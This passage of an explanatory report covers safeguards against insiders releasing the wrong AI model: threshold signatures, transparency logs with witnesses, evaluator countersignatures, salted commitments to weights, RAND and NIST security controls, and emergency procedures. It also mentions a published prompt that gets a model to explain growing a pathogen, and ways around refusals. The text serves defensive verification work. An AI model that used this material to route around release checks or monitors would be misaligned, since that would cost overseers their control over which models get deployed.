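Letting any of five people sign alone is worse than having a single signer, who has only a 2% chance of being corrupt. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, similarly advised developers to reduce the number of people authorised to access model weights. Requiring three of five people to sign is a sensible choice on these figures, since it makes a corrupt approval unlikely and rarely leaves the developer unable to act.

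### When the signers aren't independent

The 0.008% figure depends on the signers being independent. Suppose all five read the digest and the test results from the same dashboard, and there is a 1% chance that somebody has tampered with it. If somebody has, all five would honestly sign the wrong digest. The total risk rises to just over 1%, about 130 times higher, and requiring all five signatures wouldn't bring it below 1%.

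A shared superior has the same effect. If one executive can dismiss all five signers, the developer should worry more about whether three of them would refuse that executive's order than about whether the five are honest.

Careless signers are probably more common than corrupt ones. If each of five signers independently approves without checking 30% of the time, a bad release gets at least three approvals about 16% of the time.

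Signers can avoid depending on the dashboard by hashing the files on their own machines and looking up the evaluation record themselves. Ideally they would use different software, so that one altered program couldn't mislead them all. At least one signer should report to someone other than the executive who wants the release, such as an independent board member. AI agents that run the same model should together count as at most one signer.

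NIST suggests rotating the people who give joint approval, to reduce the risk of collusion. Rotation makes it harder for two signers to keep colluding, but it doesn't help if the next pair uses the same dashboard or has the same boss.

Official guidance can strengthen a leader's control over releases. On 16 October 2026, NIST and two other US agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents in the training and evaluation of AI agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, developers should assess the risks before a training run, evaluation or deployment and start only when leadership is satisfied. This makes it clear who is responsible, but it doesn't protect against a dishonest leader. The practices also include independent external auditors, who could provide that protection if they saw the evidence before the release.

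### Proofs from a public log

A transparency log makes approvals visible outside the company. Its operator builds a Merkle tree over the entries, adds to it as new ones arrive, and regularly signs the latest root.

Suppose a log has four entries and root R4. The operator adds Q's evaluation as entry 5 and Q's approval as entry 6. Hashing the two new entries together gives H(5,6), and hashing R4 with H(5,6) gives the new root, R6.

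An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log. For Q's approval, the proof consists of entry 5's digest and R4. The user's software hashes the approval, then hashes entry 5's digest with the result to get H(5,6). It then hashes R4 with H(5,6) and compares the result with the signed R6.

A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added to the log. Somebody who saved R4 last week needs one more digest, H(5,6), to check that R4 and the new entries give R6. If the operator had since deleted entry 2, the first half of the tree would no longer hash to R4, and the operator couldn't find a digest for the second half that made the old and new roots agree. Logs of other sizes may need a few more digests.

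These proofs protect users only if their software rejects any model whose approval comes without an inclusion proof. An insider then has to publish a bad approval in the log to use it. Without that check, the insider can keep the approval out of the log, and every proof about the entries in it will still be correct.

### Witnesses and readers

An operator can show different people different logs and still give each of them valid inclusion and consistency proofs. Outside witnesses prevent this. A witness is an organisation that remembers the last root it approved. When the operator presents a new root, the witness asks for a consistency proof and countersigns only if the new log extends the old one. The user's software accepts a root only if enough witnesses have countersigned it.

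The software has to require countersignatures from more than half of the witnesses. Suppose there are five witnesses and the software requires two. The operator could show one log to two witnesses and a different log to two others, and all four would sign in good faith. If the software requires three, two different logs need six countersignatures, so at least one witness would have to sign both, which an honest witness refuses to do. If it requires four, at least three witnesses would have to be dishonest.

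Witnesses check that the operator hasn't rewritten the log, but they don't judge its entries. If three corrupt signers approve C, the witnesses will correctly countersign a log containing that approval. The log preserves evidence that the signers can't later remove, but someone has to read it to discover the bad approval.

A monitoring program could do much of the reading and raise an alarm when an approval has no evaluation with the same digest, when an unfamiliar key signs a release, or when a server goes back to an old version. The alarm should reach people who don't work for the signers, such as the outside evaluators and large customers. Even then, a bad model will stay in service until somebody responds.

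### An evaluator's own signature

An outside evaluator can sign its result with its own key, and the deployment software can require that signature as well as the developer's. An insider would then have to deceive or corrupt a second organisation. The evaluator should state what it found when it tested the model with a particular digest, and avoid calling the model safe in general, since it may not have tested the risks that matter most to a user.

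As with any evaluation record, the countersignature proves more if the evaluator computed the digest itself. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, recommends that developers, evaluators and policymakers use the same names for levels of access. With white-box access, an evaluator can examine the model's internals; with black-box access, it can only send prompts and read replies; grey-box access lies between the two. In the signed record, the evaluator should state its level of access and whether it had the model files. An evaluator without the files can take the digest from the test server's attestation instead of relying on the developer's word.

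RUSI also recommends that developers not let security concerns hinder safety-critical evaluation. Letting an evaluator hash the files raises few such concerns, because the evaluator can do it on the developer's premises and leave with only the 32-byte digest.

After the release, the evaluator can open an ordinary customer account, request an attestation from the server and compare the digest with the one in its own record. The operator shouldn't be able to recognise the account, because it could then direct the evaluator to a server with the evaluated weights. If the operator loads another model on one day in ten, checks on 29 random days have about a 95% chance of falling on at least one of those days.

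A countersignature covers only the models that the developer declares. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) distinguish checking what developers declare from searching for what they have left out. For the search, they propose accounting for all the computing done in known data centres and looking for hidden ones. They also propose whistleblower programmes and staff interviews, which need no new technology.

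It is unclear how well whistleblower programmes work, because that depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices. Threshold signing helps because an insider who can't sign alone needs accomplices, any of whom might report the plan. If a bad release needs three willing people and each has a 20% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. This assumes that the three decide independently, which close friends might not.

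An evaluator whose signature is compulsory also gains power over the developer. It could delay a release to help a competitor, or be too lenient because it wants the next contract. The developer could require signatures from any two of three evaluators, so that no single evaluator could block or approve a release. Baker and colleagues recommend a similar safeguard for international agreements. A tool that verifies compliance might also let someone enforce it, so they suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

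### Committing to private weights

Developers of closed models may have reasons not to publish plain digests. A digest doesn't reveal the weights, but a thief could use it to prove to a buyer that a stolen copy is genuine. Competitors could also see which of the developer's products use the same model.

A salted commitment avoids both problems. The developer picks a long random number r, called the salt, and hashes it with the digest d. It publishes the result, c = H(r, d), and keeps r secret. Someone with a stolen copy can compute d but can't show that it matches c without r. If the developer uses a new salt for each product, outsiders can't tell whether two commitments refer to the same weights.

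To show an evaluator what c stands for, the developer privately reveals r and d. The evaluator hashes them and compares the result with c. An evaluator with access to the files should compute d from them, so the developer can't supply the digest of another model. The developer can't later claim that c referred to other weights, because it would need a second pair of values with the same hash.

Users can check that they are being served the evaluated model without learning d. The developer sends the salt in encrypted form to the TEE that serves the model. The TEE hashes the weights it loads, uses the hash and the salt to compute c, and includes c in its attestation. The user's software compares this with the c in the evaluator's signed record.

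If the developer loses the salt, it can no longer prove what c refers to, even if it still has the right weights. Commitments also don't stop a developer from reporting only its best checkpoint, so readers should ask how many commitments it published and whether the one in the report is older than the test.

### Giving the commitments to an outside body

Cankaya's working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* suggests a more ambitious rule. Developers would commit every checkpoint to at least one independent governing body without revealing the weights. The rule would also cover the data used between checkpoints and the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. The paper was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI.

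This is one of five sample rules for an agreement between rival states such as the United States and China. Under another, developers could use only AI systems on an approved list, even inside their own companies. A system might have to pass a standard set of evaluations to get on the list.

In the invented release, the independent body would hold dated commitments to A, B and C. If the developer presented the testers' report as evidence about C, the body could ask the developer to open the commitment to the checkpoint the testers had used, which would reveal that they had tested B. The date of C's commitment would also show whether the developer had registered C before the testers began.

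The body would have to store only 320 kB of commitments for 10,000 checkpoints. If each checkpoint is 2 TB and the developer hashes 2 GB per second, computing the commitments would take about 116 days, or a little over a week with 16 parallel streams.

A developer could still train a model and never register it. To address this, Cankaya proposes attaching devices called network taps to the cables of the AI servers. The developer would keep the full record of what the hardware did, and the verifier would receive only signed hashes of it. The verifier could later pick random parts of the record, which the developer would have to open in a secure environment that releases only an agreed answer.

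Cankaya expects such checks to work mainly by deterrence. A party that wants to stay undetected has a reason not to cheat if the chance of being caught, multiplied by the cost of being caught, exceeds the expected gain. With a 5% chance of detection, cheating to gain $10 million is no longer worthwhile if being caught costs more than $200 million. The same reasoning applies to an insider considering signing a bad release, although someone acting from conviction or under threat may not make this calculation.

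Deterrence fails if a cheater can blame every mismatch on a fault. Cankaya points out that a hash can fail to match because of deliberate evasion, a memory error or a mistake in the checking software. The parties would need to test the system first to learn how often it raises false alarms, and to agree on an investigation that ends with a finding of error or malice. A developer needs the same kind of procedure for its own log, and the people whose release triggered the alarm shouldn't run the investigation.

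The paper is an early draft by one researcher, who invites experts to correct it. Its network taps would need physical guards and a good deal of new engineering. Registering commitments doesn't depend on that equipment, so a government institute could start with that if developers agreed to take part.

### What security standards ask for

RAND's 2024 study defined five security levels for protecting weights, from basic measures against amateurs to defences against the most capable states. It offered them as guidelines, not requirements. Its priority measures included reducing the number of people authorised to access the weights and setting up programmes against insider threats. RAND considered the priority measures feasible within a year, but none was widely used at the time.

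RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published on 25 August 2026, sets out 262 controls for the middle level to protect against organised cybercrime and insiders. The controls address 31 types of attack, and RAND designed them so that a developer could introduce them in stages within six to 12 months.

RAND adapted the controls from a NIST catalogue that includes dual authorisation, which requires two authorised people to approve an action before it can happen. NIST lets each organisation decide which actions need this. RAND's summary of SL3 lists insiders as a threat but has no specific rule for release signatures or joint approval, so a developer's claim to meet SL3 shouldn't by itself convince an outsider that several people approved a release.

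RAND's security levels grew out of concern about theft. Limits on outgoing data can stop an insider from copying 2 TB of weights, but not from approving the wrong model, which requires signing only a 32-byte digest. Banerjee and Aarne argue that protection against tampering has received too little attention and has no equivalent of RAND's framework.

Thiergart and colleagues' draft is more specific about joint approval. It is meant for SL5, the highest security level, which should withstand operations with budgets of up to $1 billion and the equivalent of 1,000 experts. Two people would have to approve critical operations on the most sensitive models or the keys that protect them. For operations on weights, at least one of them would have to be a "custodian", a person with the highest level of vetting. A developer could enforce joint approval with split keys or with software that blocks the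 operation until both people approve it.

The draft also calls for a programme against insider threats that brings together security, legal and personnel staff. It quotes NIST guidance that conflicts with colleagues and continuing signs of discontent precede some insider crimes. Managers might notice these before any computer detects them, but searching personnel records for them raises privacy concerns. The task force doesn't yet know whether private companies can vet people well enough without help from governments.

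A developer can require joint approval without claiming to withstand its most capable insiders. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) analyses a model laboratory in which several people must approve access to especially sensitive assets. Its security is designed to resist unsophisticated insiders, but its threat model excludes sophisticated ones. Outsiders should ask how many signatures a developer requires and which insiders it has planned for.

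### Delay, lost keys and emergency fixes

Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that many of these protections slow people down enough to discourage companies from adopting them. The delay comes mainly from the reviews, since signing takes seconds. If three signers each need half a day to read the evidence and they work one after another, the reviews take a day and a half. They can work at the same time only if the files and evaluation records are ready for all of them.

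Key shares can also be lost. If signing takes three of five shares, the developer can lose two and still sign. If it loses a third, nobody can sign with that key again, and every user's software needs a new public key before it can accept another release. The developer should replace a lost share immediately. With a suitable scheme, the remaining signers can create new shares without changing the public key, as long as they also delete the old ones.

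If a complete copy of the key is kept in a safe, anyone who can open the safe alone can bypass the threshold and sign alone. An administrator who can replace all five signers can also bypass it. Changing the list of signers should therefore need at least as many approvals as a release, and the change should appear in the public log.

Approval rules are hardest to follow in an emergency. NIST warns organisations to consider the risks of dual authorisation when public safety depends on an immediate response. Suppose that on a Sunday somebody publishes a prompt that makes Q explain how to grow a pathogen. The developer can't wait until Monday for three signatures, but an insider could invent an emergency to get a bad model past the signers.

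A reasonable solution is to make stopping a model easier than starting one. Any engineer on duty could take Q offline, while loading a replacement would still need three people. This fits the October practices from NIST and the other agencies, which call for ways to stop an agent's activity quickly and for leadership's agreement before work resumes. An engineer could misuse this power, but the company would notice at once and could restart the service.

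If customers can't do without the service, the signers could approve one older, fully evaluated version in advance for emergencies. The engineer on duty could load that version and no other. The signers would have to review their choice regularly, because outsiders may since have found a way around that version's refusals.

Updating a filter may be quicker than replacing the weights. The developer could let two people approve an emergency filter that blocks the published prompt, and their approval would expire after three days. The deployment software would publish the exception in the log and alert the outside evaluators. If nobody had properly tested and approved the filter before the three days ended, the software would take the model offline. Without a fixed deadline, a tired team could leave the temporary arrangement in place for months.
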